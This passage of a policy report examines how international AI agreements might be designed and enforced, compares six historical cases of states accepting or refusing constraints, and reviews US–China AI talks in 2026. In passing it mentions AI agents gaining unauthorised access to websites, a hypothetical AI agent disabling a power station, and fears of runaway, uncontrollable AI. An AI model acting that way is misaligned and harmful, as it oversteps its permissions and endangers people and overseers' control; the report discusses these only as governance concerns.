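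| Aarne and Petrie | Participating states; in one version, all or most must sign changes to the chips' rules | What chips compute, and whether anyone has altered them | By ending verification, or by gradually making chips without the controls |
| Finke | The parties, on proposals from a new organisation | Computing used in training, and progress on safety | Four months' notice after extraordinary events; otherwise the deal ends after five years unless the parties agree to continue |

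Scher and colleagues give the United States and China control of their draft agreement because no agreement would work without them. Other countries could join and suggest amendments, but the council's decisions would bind them. This control also weakens inspection, because investigating a suspected site requires the council's consensus, and the United States or China could block an investigation on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by keeping inspectors at declared sites and allowing both countries to use their own intelligence. It also requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve every training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Either side could refuse, so in a dispute each country could stop much of the other's permitted work.

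Controls built into AI chips could work in two ways. The chips might only report what their owners do, leaving other states to retaliate against violations. A state could leave such an agreement overnight, but the others could respond just as quickly. Alternatively, the chips could block forbidden work under rules that no state could change alone. Leaving would then be slow, because a state would have to build up a stock of chips without the controls. That makes this arrangement safer if even a brief breach might be decisive. But a state that secretly found a way around the controls could also refuse to sign any change to the rules, which would keep every other state bound by them.

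Finke assumes a cap on computing like the draft treaty's, but with no way to shut down another country's chips. Compliance would depend mainly on reputation. During the five years, the new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and harm to society. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it.

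### How a way out can bring a strong actor in

Suppose a strong actor expects to gain 1 point a year from an agreement if conditions stay as they are, and to lose 4 points a year if a country outside the agreement catches up. It thinks the first outcome is 70 per cent likely and the second 30 per cent. If it cannot leave the agreement, its expected result is (0.7 × 1) − (0.3 × 4), or −0.5, so it refuses to sign. If it can leave as soon as the outsider catches up, it avoids the loss and its expected result is 0.7, so it signs.

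The strong actor's partners have reason to worry about the same clause, because that actor could also use it when its own developers were close to a breakthrough. Requiring "extraordinary events" for withdrawal is only a slight restraint, since the departing government decides whether they have occurred. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under such a clause. A treaty without an exit clause might not keep a state in compliance either. International law generally does not let states withdraw from such a treaty, but Finke expects a government that sees no acceptable way out to be more likely to break the rules.

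A notice period gives the remaining parties time to prepare. Finke's four months is roughly how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build. It would let signatories respond to an outsider that was catching up, but would leave them little time to respond when a member left. Twelve months protects the others better, but a government that feels in danger may not wait that long. The draft treaty's demand that a departing state surrender its large chip clusters would make leaving much less attractive, but would probably do the same for signing. If a nuclear power refused to hand them over, the others would have to accept the refusal or use sanctions, sabotage or force, all of which the draft allows.

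A short agreement lowers the stakes of the first negotiation, so by Fearon's reasoning states should settle sooner when the terms will bind them for five years rather than indefinitely. But the threat of punishment weakens as the agreement nears its end. In the earlier example, if δ is 0.9 and cheating takes three months to discover, a state gains by cheating once fewer than eight months remain. A rival that expects this may cheat earlier, and the agreement can collapse before it expires. Uncertainty about the end date, or a good chance of renewal, reduces the problem. Developers could also spend the last months legally preparing to expand as soon as the limits expire.

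Reciprocal reductions also make signing less risky. Each state gives up some capacity only as the other does, so neither loses much if the other stops. But the parties may spend years arguing over the formula. If the stronger state has 100 units of computing power and its rival has 40, halving both leaves the stronger state ahead, 50 to 20. The rival will prefer a common limit of 40, which would remove that lead.

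Scher and colleagues propose starting with information-sharing and other measures to build confidence, then adding restrictions in stages. A reluctant government would have to concede less at the start, but the parties could stop at any stage and keep the chips they had not yet given up. Even the full agreement would let countries keep chips at monitored sites to run existing models. If states destroyed those chips and closed the factories that make them, a country that wanted to resume training might need ten years or more to rebuild. Keeping the chips preserves the benefits of today's AI and makes the agreement easier to accept, but a state that broke away could start training again much sooner.

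## When strong states accepted constraints in other fields, and when they refused

Strong states have sometimes agreed to rules that restricted them. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, the political scientist John Ikenberry set out to explain why American alliances outlasted the Soviet threat, although many realists had expected them to decline. He argued that realists overlooked how far international institutions bind their members, including the strongest.

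In Ikenberry's account, a state that emerges from a major war with a large lead in power knows that the lead will shrink, while weaker states fear that it will dominate or abandon them. The leader therefore offers to limit how it uses its power if the others accept rules that suit it. If those rules are hard to change, the leader still benefits from them after its rivals catch up. He expected such bargains to be easiest when the gap in power was large and the states were democracies, whose open politics make promises more believable. Deudney and Ikenberry, in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, called security institutions that tie states to one another in this way "co-binding".

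Suppose a leading state gains 10 units a year while it is ahead and unrestricted, but only 2 a year once others catch up. Under agreed rules it would gain 7 a year while ahead and 5 afterwards. Accepting the rules therefore gives it 3 units a year less while it leads and 3 more a year afterwards. Over 20 years, it should accept them only if it expects to lose its lead within ten years.

Realists object that a state strong enough to write the rules can also break them. The US promise to exchange dollars for gold was central to the post-war monetary system, but the United States broke that promise in 1971 when keeping it became too costly. Ikenberry could answer that most of the other post-war institutions survived.

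By his argument, the American lead in AI of about seven months is short enough to give Washington a reason to secure favourable rules now. But China has little reason to accept rules that favour the leader when it expects to catch up soon. If Washington believed its lead could become permanent, it would have no reason to offer the bargain at all.

Strong states accepted a constraint in four of six cases from other fields and refused in the other two. The cases show who wanted weaker rules, what changed, what procedure governments used and what they conceded.

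### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists in California proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

The European Community led the resistance, with Japan and the Soviet Union on the same side. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, recalls that company executives often sat on European delegations and that the Americans found an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer. Benedick was the chief American negotiator and so not a neutral witness, but the letterhead is a specific detail that supports his claim that industry and government worked closely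 together.

The American position had changed earlier, partly because of rules at home. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market because of a ban on CFCs in most spray cans. DuPont, the largest producer, at first resisted further regulation. In the early 1980s it stopped funding research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs remained available. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. By 1986 DuPont's staff expected strict American regulation unless industry acted to prevent it, and their own modelling showed that growing CFC production would damage the ozone layer. That September the company publicly supported international limits.

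DuPont also stood to gain. CFCs had become a poor business, while substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. DuPont's managers later said they had simply followed the science, but the timing does not fully support this, since strong evidence linking CFCs to the ozone hole arrived only after the treaty was signed. A quick profit from substitutes cannot have been DuPont's only aim either, because it wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years when American regulators wanted ten. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that science, politics and commercial interest were all necessary.

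Two provisions reduced the risk of acting while competitors did not. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it, so it would bind no country while most of the market remained outside it. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year after the treaty took effect. A producer outside the treaty would therefore lose much of its export market.

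Europe won concessions as well. Its members could meet their consumption limits jointly, and the final cut was much weaker than the phase-out American regulators wanted. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply, but India and China joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help pay for the change, so the threat of lost trade was not enough to bring them in.

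Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 Montreal Protocol a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution that later developments made effective. New evidence, expert panels and companies that found replacements helped governments extend the controls from 8 chemicals to more than 90. Members could also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals already covered, and the result bound everyone. Institutionalists can cite that procedure to explain how a modest rule became strong, though realists can reply that the United States, the strongest state involved, had wanted strict limits from the start.

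### The Partial Test Ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks on ending nuclear tests in 1958. They disagreed mainly about inspection, because instruments abroad could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three.

An agreement had become more attractive because radioactive fallout from tests was turning up in milk and children's teeth, even in countries without nuclear weapons, and because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. In July 1963 the three negotiated a treaty in less than two weeks by leaving out underground tests. It banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect largely from outside the other's territory, so nobody had to admit inspectors.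 Each side would have discovered a violation quickly, which made the condition about delays in detection easy to meet.

The exemption also helped win approval at home. President Kennedy promised the American military a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Most of the nuclear tests in history took place after the treaty. It was therefore a shallow limit on weapons development, in Downs and colleagues' sense of the word. It still required a real change to limit fallout, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested in the atmosphere as recently as 1962.

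The treaty fits Ikenberry's theory in one respect. Its three founders already had advanced weapons and each kept a veto over amendments, while newcomers would have to learn to test underground. China denounced the treaty as an attempt to preserve a nuclear monopoly and, like France, refused to sign it. China exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere the following year. The founders accepted the limit even though two determined states did not join.

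### Blinding lasers

In the 1980s Sweden and Switzerland tried to have governments condemn lasers meant to blind soldiers. Most states thought such weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held four meetings of experts to establish what the weapons could do, and in 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons considered a ban.

Doswald-Beck, who worked for the ICRC, describes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) how support for the protocol grew. At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, 25 countries backed a protocol and only the United States opposed one. The conference would probably work by consensus, as the autonomous weapons talks do now, so the United States could have blocked the protocol.

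Pressure for a ban then grew. A Chinese company advertised a laser that could injure an enemy's eyes, which made it easier to believe that such weapons would spread quickly. Human Rights Watch published details of American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress asked the Secretary of Defense in July to support a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, the Pentagon announced that it prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations.

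The policy required the American military to give up little. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), the United States had spent more than $400 million on battlefield lasers without fully fielding one, and people who worked on the programmes thought them of very limited use. The day before the announcement, the United States had approved a contract for 50 prototypes of a rifle-mounted laser that could burn a retina at about 900 metres. The army described it as a weapon against optical equipment. The words "unenhanced vision" kept the weapon outside the ban, because a soldier looking through binoculars has enhanced vision. The Pentagon nevertheless cancelled it that autumn, so the political pressure achieved more than the text required.

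The final protocol followed the American wording closely. A small group of the states most concerned settled the hardest passages in private and presented them to the others as the only possible version. Ten states also wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would need verification, and the conference dropped the proposal. Supporters did obtain a ban on transferring the weapons. India backed a clause on consultation about compliance, but the delegates ran out of time for it.

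The ICRC's *Ban on blinding laser weapons now in force* (1998) describes the ban as the first since 1868 to outlaw a weapon before armies deployed it. That may overstate how new the weapon was, since Human Rights Watch quotes an American military report that laser eye injuries had probably occurred in the Iran–Iraq war. But no army depended on blinding lasers, which made a ban much easier to accept. At the conference that adopted the ban, governments failed to agree on tighter rules for landmines, which many armies used.

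### The Basel capital accord

In the Basel accord of 1988, central bankers and regulators from the main financial centres agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. Capital absorbs a bank's losses before depositors suffer any. The strongest financial powers wanted a stricter rule, and Japan was the most important state with reason to resist. Its banks held little capital and had taken more than a third of international lending during the 1980s.

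After Latin American countries had trouble repaying their debts in 1982, Congress told American regulators to raise capital requirements and to seek similar rules abroad. Talks in Basel moved slowly, and in January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a common standard, implying that foreign banks might have to meet it to operate in New York and London. Japan reached an understanding with them that year, and the rest of the Basel committee followed. Like the Brussels Effect, this pressure relied on market access, but the two governments applied it deliberately to obtain an agreement.

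In a 1989 article, Ethan Kapstein explained the accord through what he called the regulator's dilemma. Each regulator wanted its banks to be safe, and everyone would gain from a more stable banking system. But a regulator that demanded more capital than other countries did would handicap its own banks abroad. In his account, central bankers increasingly agreed about the danger, which made a common rule possible, and the United States and Britain then used their power to bring it about.

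In *Redistributive Cooperation*, Oatley and Nabors (1998) reject shared gains as the explanation for the accord. They argue that American politicians wanted to satisfy voters angry with the banks without putting those banks at a disadvantage, so they imposed costs on foreign competitors. On their account, governments agreed only after the United States used its financial power to remove the status quo as an option, much as Gruber described for the North American trade agreement.

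The accord's stated aims, to strengthen the banking system and to reduce unequal competition, support both accounts. American pressure doesn't settle the matter either, because a government might welcome greater stability and still hope that others would pay for it. Better evidence would be an estimate of whether Japan was worse off under the accord than if nobody had raised standards. Japan did obtain one valuable concession, which allowed its banks to count 45 per cent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. This made compliance fairly easy during the stock market boom but left the banks vulnerable when share prices fell after 1989.

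### The Mine Ban Treaty

After the 1995 conference failed to agree on landmines, Canada invited governments that wanted a full ban on anti-personnel mines to negotiate separately. They completed the text in Oslo in September 1997, at a conference that could decide by a two-thirds majority. The United States took part and asked for an exception for Korea, a delay of several years and changes that would protect some of its mixed mine systems. The other governments refused, and the United States did not join the 122 countries that signed the treaty on 3 and 4 December, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts.

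This case is difficult for Ikenberry because the United States in 1997 was a democracy with an unusually large lead over every rival, which is when he would most expect it to bind itself. But American commanders thought mines important to the defence of South Korea, and the treaty banning them offered the United States no comparable gain.

The treaty may still have influenced states outside it. Before the campaign for a ban, more than 50 countries had made anti-personnel mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) now lists 15 non-members that produce them or keep the option to do so, of which only five appear to be active producers. Many former producers joined the treaty, however, so the decline mostly reflects what members did. The American record is mixed. The United States stopped exporting the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, and hardly used them after the 1991 Gulf War.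 If a norm restrained it, that norm did not stop presidents from reversing their predecessors' policies. Obama gave up using the mines outside Korea in 2014, Trump lifted that limit in 2020, Biden restored it in 2022 and Trump removed it again in 2025.

According to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*, researchers found images suggesting that American forces scattered anti-vehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. The treaty does not ban anti-vehicle mines, but the system the researchers identified normally drops anti-personnel mines as well. Russia, which has not joined the treaty, has used anti-personnel mines on a huge scale in Ukraine.

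That war led to the treaty's first withdrawals. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left in 2025 and 2026, citing the threat from Russia, according to the AFP report in Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Poland is preparing to buy almost 15 million mines. Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty during the war, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. It has also made and used new mines. Three countries, including Lebanon, joined over the same period, and 162 remain members. Most of them do not border a hostile army that uses mines, so the membership count overstates the evidence of restraint.

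### The shipping framework

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, drafted a Net-Zero Framework to cut ships' greenhouse gas emissions. Ships whose fuel exceeded emissions limits would have to pay, and the money would help poorer countries make the change. In April 2025 governments approved the draft by 63 votes to 16. Formal adoption that October required a two-thirds majority of the treaty members voting.

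The United States opposed the charge, along with Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers. Before the October meeting, it threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the charge, as WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* reports. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions.

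Majority voting was therefore available, but it did not protect the framework. Adoption would have required votes from 71 of the 106 governments that took a side in October, and only 49 had opposed delay. Some that wanted more time might have voted yes if forced to choose, but support had clearly weakened since April. A government can use threats to change votes as well as to discourage signatures, so a majority rule reduces a strong state's influence less than the formal count implies.

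Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework came through the September negotiations largely intact. But when delegates met again on 30 November, the IMO gave the ordinary committee the day it had reserved for a possible adoption vote, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). Changing the timetable postponed the decision before anyone voted.

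The December meeting ended with a weaker text that is likely to be a basis for further talks. It would replace the two levels of emissions targets with a single level that would split at an unspecified date. Shipowners that missed a target could invest in cleaner shipping projects, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) quotes a delegate as saying that "no one really knows" how this would work. Ships would not have to comply before about 2030. According to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*, governments could approve the alternative in April 2027 and adopt it in October, and they have postponed the original framework to the same month. The EU, China, Brazil and small island states still back the original.

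The United States could ignore the landmine treaty because it placed no constraints on countries that stayed out. It had more reason to fight the shipping rules, because countries that join IMO treaties apply them to foreign ships in their ports, including ships from countries that have not joined. An AI agreement that governments enforced through market access would affect outsiders in a similar way, so its supporters should expect a strong opponent to try to stop it rather than just decline to join.

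### Comparing the six cases

| Case | Who wanted weaker rules | What changed | Procedure | What supporters conceded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | European Community, Japan, Soviet Union | Ozone hole, American regulation, prospects for substitutes | Treaty conference; high threshold for taking effect | A cut by half instead of a phase-out; joint European limits; delay for poorer countries |
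| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | All three founders wanted to keep testing | Fear of fallout and nuclear war | Talks among three governments | Underground tests |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | United States | Pressure from Congress and campaigners; fear of spread | Consensus | Narrow definition; no production ban or verification |
| Basel accord, 1988 | Japan, among others | American and British threat to market access | Agreement among regulators | Shareholding gains counted as capital |
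| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | United States, Russia, China and others | Little; they stayed out | Separate forum with two-thirds voting | No exception for Korea |
| Shipping framework, 2025–2026 | United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia | American threats reduced support | Two-thirds needed for adoption, simple majority for delay | A weaker alternative, not yet adopted |

States sometimes accept a constraint because it is easy to comply with, and this explanation fits the laser ban best. DuPont's hopes for substitutes made the Montreal Protocol less burdensome for the United States, and the test ban was less burdensome because it still allowed underground testing. But the United States opposed the shipping rules even though their direct burden on it was low, since only a very small share of the world's merchant fleet flies the American flag. It objected in principle to a global charge and had oil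 and gas producers to protect.

Fear of shared harm was strong in the ozone and nuclear cases, where damage crossed borders. Climate change also causes harm across borders, but the United States and Saudi Arabia still did not accept the shipping framework. Shared harm seems to matter less when governments disagree about how serious it is or when some earn a great deal from the activity that causes it.

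States usually want their rivals to accept the same limits. The Montreal Protocol's threshold for entry into force and Basel's common capital standard gave them some assurance that rivals would. Finland and Poland, however, joined the landmine treaty in 2012 even though Russia had not, so reciprocity does not explain why they joined. Its absence does help explain why they later left, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made the imbalance more dangerous.

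Verification shaped the test ban, whose scope closely matched what each side could detect. But it doesn't explain why states accepted the laser protocol, which has no inspections. The parties could do without inspections partly because cheating offered little military advantage. Cheating on a limit on training the most capable AI models, however, could offer a large one.

Penalties for outsiders worked in Basel and, combined with funding, in Montreal. No such penalty supported the test ban or the laser protocol. In the shipping talks, the United States used the same tactic against the rule's supporters. The outcome depends on who controls access to the larger market, and on AI the United States has more to withhold than most of the states that want strong rules.

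In all four cases of acceptance, exemptions let the reluctant state keep much of what it valued, such as underground testing, lasers against optical equipment or a favourable definition of capital. But flexibility did not win over the opponents of the shipping framework. Island states had originally wanted a flat levy and already considered the framework a compromise, and even the weaker December text is not assured of a majority. An exemption helps only if it covers the opponent's main objection, and some opponents object to having any rule.

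### How far the comparison reaches

The six conditions can each be present or absent, which gives 64 possible combinations. There are only six cases, so many explanations would fit them. Some conditions, such as a low cost of compliance, are also easy to find once the outcome is known. A fair test would require measuring them before the talks ended, as it would for power in Krasner's argument.

The cases are not a random sample either. Scholars write about Montreal because it succeeded, and the comparison includes the two refusals because they are well known. A better study would list every international rule that governments proposed in a given period, including those that never reached a conference, and count how many of them strong states accepted.

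AI development is harder for outsiders to observe than activity in these fields. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere leaves traces abroad, and CFC producers had a reliable system for reporting their output before the Montreal talks began. But a developer can train a model in a data centre whose purpose is hard to establish from outside, and later copy the model in minutes.

AI also changes faster than these negotiations moved. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the treaty, and nine between the Swedish and Swiss proposal on lasers and the protocol. In a process that long, the AI models negotiators had in mind at the start would be obsolete well before the end. Montreal's procedure for tightening limits by vote would partly solve this problem, but the strong actors would have to accept it first.

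Private companies made CFCs too, so private ownership alone does not rule out agreement. But CFCs were a small and barely profitable part of DuPont's business, and the company expected to earn more from their substitutes. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the models that a treaty might limit are the main product. The closest equivalents to DuPont's substitutes would be testing services or chips with built-in controls, and most of the companies that could profit from selling these do not make the models a treaty would restrict.

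## The US–China talks on advanced AI

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in November 2023, when President Biden met Xi in Woodside, California. Since then the two governments have agreed to continue talking, to leave decisions on nuclear weapons to humans, and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Neither has publicly accepted a limit on the models its developers may build.

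### Talks under Biden

At Woodside, Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about setting up an emergency channel for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. Biden and Xi authorised talks between officials, which opened in Geneva in May 2024.

The Geneva meeting disappointed the large American delegation, which wanted to discuss risk. Four people who attended told the newspaper that Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American export controls, which Beijing believes are meant to hold China back.

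American officials have explained China's lack of interest in different ways. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought they were less focused than Americans on artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that could perform any intellectual task a person can) and so less worried about losing control of one. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is as indifferent as it claims. Leaders of its top laboratories have complained that they lack the computing power to compete at the frontier.

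Better evidence of danger could change China's position if Sullivan is right, but if Remler is right, China may have been holding out for something in return. Both men are American, so their evidence of Chinese motives is second-hand.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes their statement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Sullivan called the accord "a breaking of the seal" and urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but the team did not seem very interested.

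### Three summits in 2026

The US government became interested in talks again in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that many in industry and government regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both governments had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

The two governments published little about AI during that visit. According to a Council on Foreign Relations briefing, neither side had issued an account of the second day, so analysts had to rely mainly on interviews with American officials. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges"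 on AI and that a formal dialogue would follow (South China Morning Post, 2026).

Xi visited Washington from 24 to 26 September. He urged safeguards on the first day to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). By the end of the visit, both governments had announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs but quotes analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

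Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. The table separates what both sides said about AI after each meeting from what only one side said.

| Meeting | Both governments | American account only | Chinese account only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | They will hold talks on AI | The talks will cover safety protocols | The talks should improve AI governance |
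| Washington, September | A dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | The leaders agreed on the term "super intelligence"; the dialogue will meet by November | The UN should have a central role in AI governance |
| Shenzhen, November | They should work together on AI risks | "Joint guardrails"; humans involved in military decisions | AI should always remain under human control |

It is unclear how many times the dialogue has met. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, called the November session the "next exchange", while Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* called it the first. Neither China's official account of events in Shenzhen nor KJZZ's report mentions a separate session of the dialogue there.

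The evidence for the understanding on military decisions comes from American officials, chiefly Bessent, who described it on television the day after the meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports Xi's general call for human control but does not mention military decisions. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding. Xi may well have agreed to it at the meeting, since it is close to his public position. But without a written text, Beijing could later dispute Bessent's wording.

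The leaders were willing to put other sensitive matters in writing. On the same day, they and Putin issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how the understanding on military AI would work or how anyone would monitor it.

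### What the incident channel lacks

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the talks, because both governments announced it. But they have not published a definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one or the names of the offices responsible. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. California already requires such reports from large developers, but no federal law does.

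Specialists disagree about how serious an incident should be to trigger a warning. Triolo suggested that an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would probably have been serious enough for Triolo's threshold, but might not have been for Chan's. A lower threshold produces more warnings but reveals more about each country's developers. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

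A warning from Washington could help Beijing judge whether an AI incident was deliberate. Suppose an American AI agent disables a Chinese power station, and Beijing thinks there is an even chance that the attack was deliberate. Suppose also that Washington would send a warning 80 per cent of the time after an accident, and would falsely claim an accident 20 per cent of the time after a deliberate attack. If a warning arrives, Beijing's estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate should fall to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8), or 20 per cent. If none arrives, it should rise to 80 per cent.

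Beijing can learn something from Washington's warning of an accident only if Washington would be less likely to claim an accident after a deliberate attack. Silence is also hard to interpret without an agreed threshold for reporting, because the other government may have considered the incident too small to report.

Even a well-run channel for reporting accidents would not limit development. A developer could continue training a dangerous model as long as its government reported the accidents. The two governments also have not announced any way to check whether reports are complete.

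### What each side wanted and avoided

Washington wanted to discuss shared dangers without giving up its lead. After the September summit, Bessent suggested that the dialogue could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak. The United States could cooperate with China on both without slowing its own developers. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent stressed that the two countries would keep competing even as they exchanged testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

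The Trump administration also wanted its own name for the technology. After the September summit, it presented the term "super intelligence" as accepted by both leaders, and in November Trump said Xi liked it. Chinese officials have kept using other wording. Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, called the new forum an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", and the Chinese account of Shenzhen also refers to artificial intelligence.

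Trump's officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers usually mean something much narrower. A limit on military "super intelligence" could therefore cover the targeting software armies use today, or only machines that do not yet exist, depending on which definition applies.

Beijing wanted its cooperation with Washington to be part of a wider international system. Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance but said that the UN should have the central role. This position lets China deal directly with the United States while still appealing to the many countries outside the talks. It also lets China keep arguing against rules made by Washington and its allies.

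#### Chips as a bargaining issue

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. According to AsiaOne, the rules cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

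The chips Washington is willing to sell may be worth little as a concession. The best chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, from the company's second tier. Bessent said Chinese customers had ordered few of them while their country built up its own supply. He also thought China was probably many years behind in chips. If so, it would value the most advanced American chips highly, but Washington refuses to sell those.

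American policy is also hard for China to predict. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured chip sales to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish. Trump said after Shenzhen that he wanted China to have only older chips and would accept selling it no chips at all, though he recognised that China would then make its own. Congress could tighten the rules further, so an American negotiator's promise of access to chips might not last.

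US export controls slow China's AI development without requiring Washington to limit itself, which gives the United States less reason to negotiate a mutual limit. But China may give up less by accepting a limit on computing power, because the controls already keep it from buying as much as it wants.

### Why the talks moved in 2026

Alarm at new capabilities best explains why Washington returned to the subject. The administration had shown little interest in talks for more than a year, then changed course within weeks of learning what Mythos could do. The July break-in at Hugging Face came too late to explain the May agreement, but it may have helped turn a general dialogue into a plan for reporting incidents. The evidence comes partly from American officials, who have reason to present their diplomacy as a response to danger. The alarm had limited effects, since Trump still opposed new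 guardrails in late September.

Events in November cast doubt on another explanation, that China is offering cooperation on AI in exchange for relief on trade. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing wants to head off new American tariffs and export controls, and AI and trade were both on the agenda at all three summits. But under such a bargain, progress on AI should have come with progress on trade. In November, both leaders promised more cooperation on AI even though Washington had just tightened its chip rules and the governments still announced no starting date for tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods.

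A weaker version of the trade explanation is more plausible. Both leaders wanted friendly summits while their trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, remained fragile. A general promise about AI gave them something to announce without giving up much. That would help explain why the promises were vague.

Finally, the two governments may want to manage advanced AI without other states. Trump described the planned guardrails as something for "the two of us", and Global Times reported that he portrayed the United States and China as the only leading players. American preparations for the G20 summit in Miami also suggest this. Sources cited in Patrick (2026), *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, said that Washington had cut back the agenda and treated the summit as a setting for the two leaders to meet.

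A wish to exclude other countries explains the two-country format of the talks better than their timing, since the US administration rejected global governance throughout 2025 without seeking an AI dialogue with Beijing. This explanation also fits poorly with China's public support for the UN, though Beijing has gained status because Washington has been willing to treat it as the only other country that matters.

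The next few months could help distinguish these explanations. If the trade truce breaks down and the dialogue stops with it, trade probably held the dialogue together. If the dialogue survives a breakdown and the two sides meet soon after each serious incident, alarm is a more likely explanation. An invitation to Britain or the UN's scientific panel would be evidence against the idea that the two countries want to keep others out.

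### How much more the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the two countries could agree on. The United States is ahead in AI, he said, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. China would find it hard to accept an agreement that froze the American lead, and the United States would find it hard to accept one that helped China catch up.

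Chinese experts have also urged caution. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told Bloomberg that summits would not change Washington's basic choice to compete and warned against "excessive illusions". Some Americans fear that China would use its weaker position to obtain better terms. The Los Angeles Times cites earlier negotiations on cybersecurity and China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which Washington came to believe had put American companies at a disadvantage.

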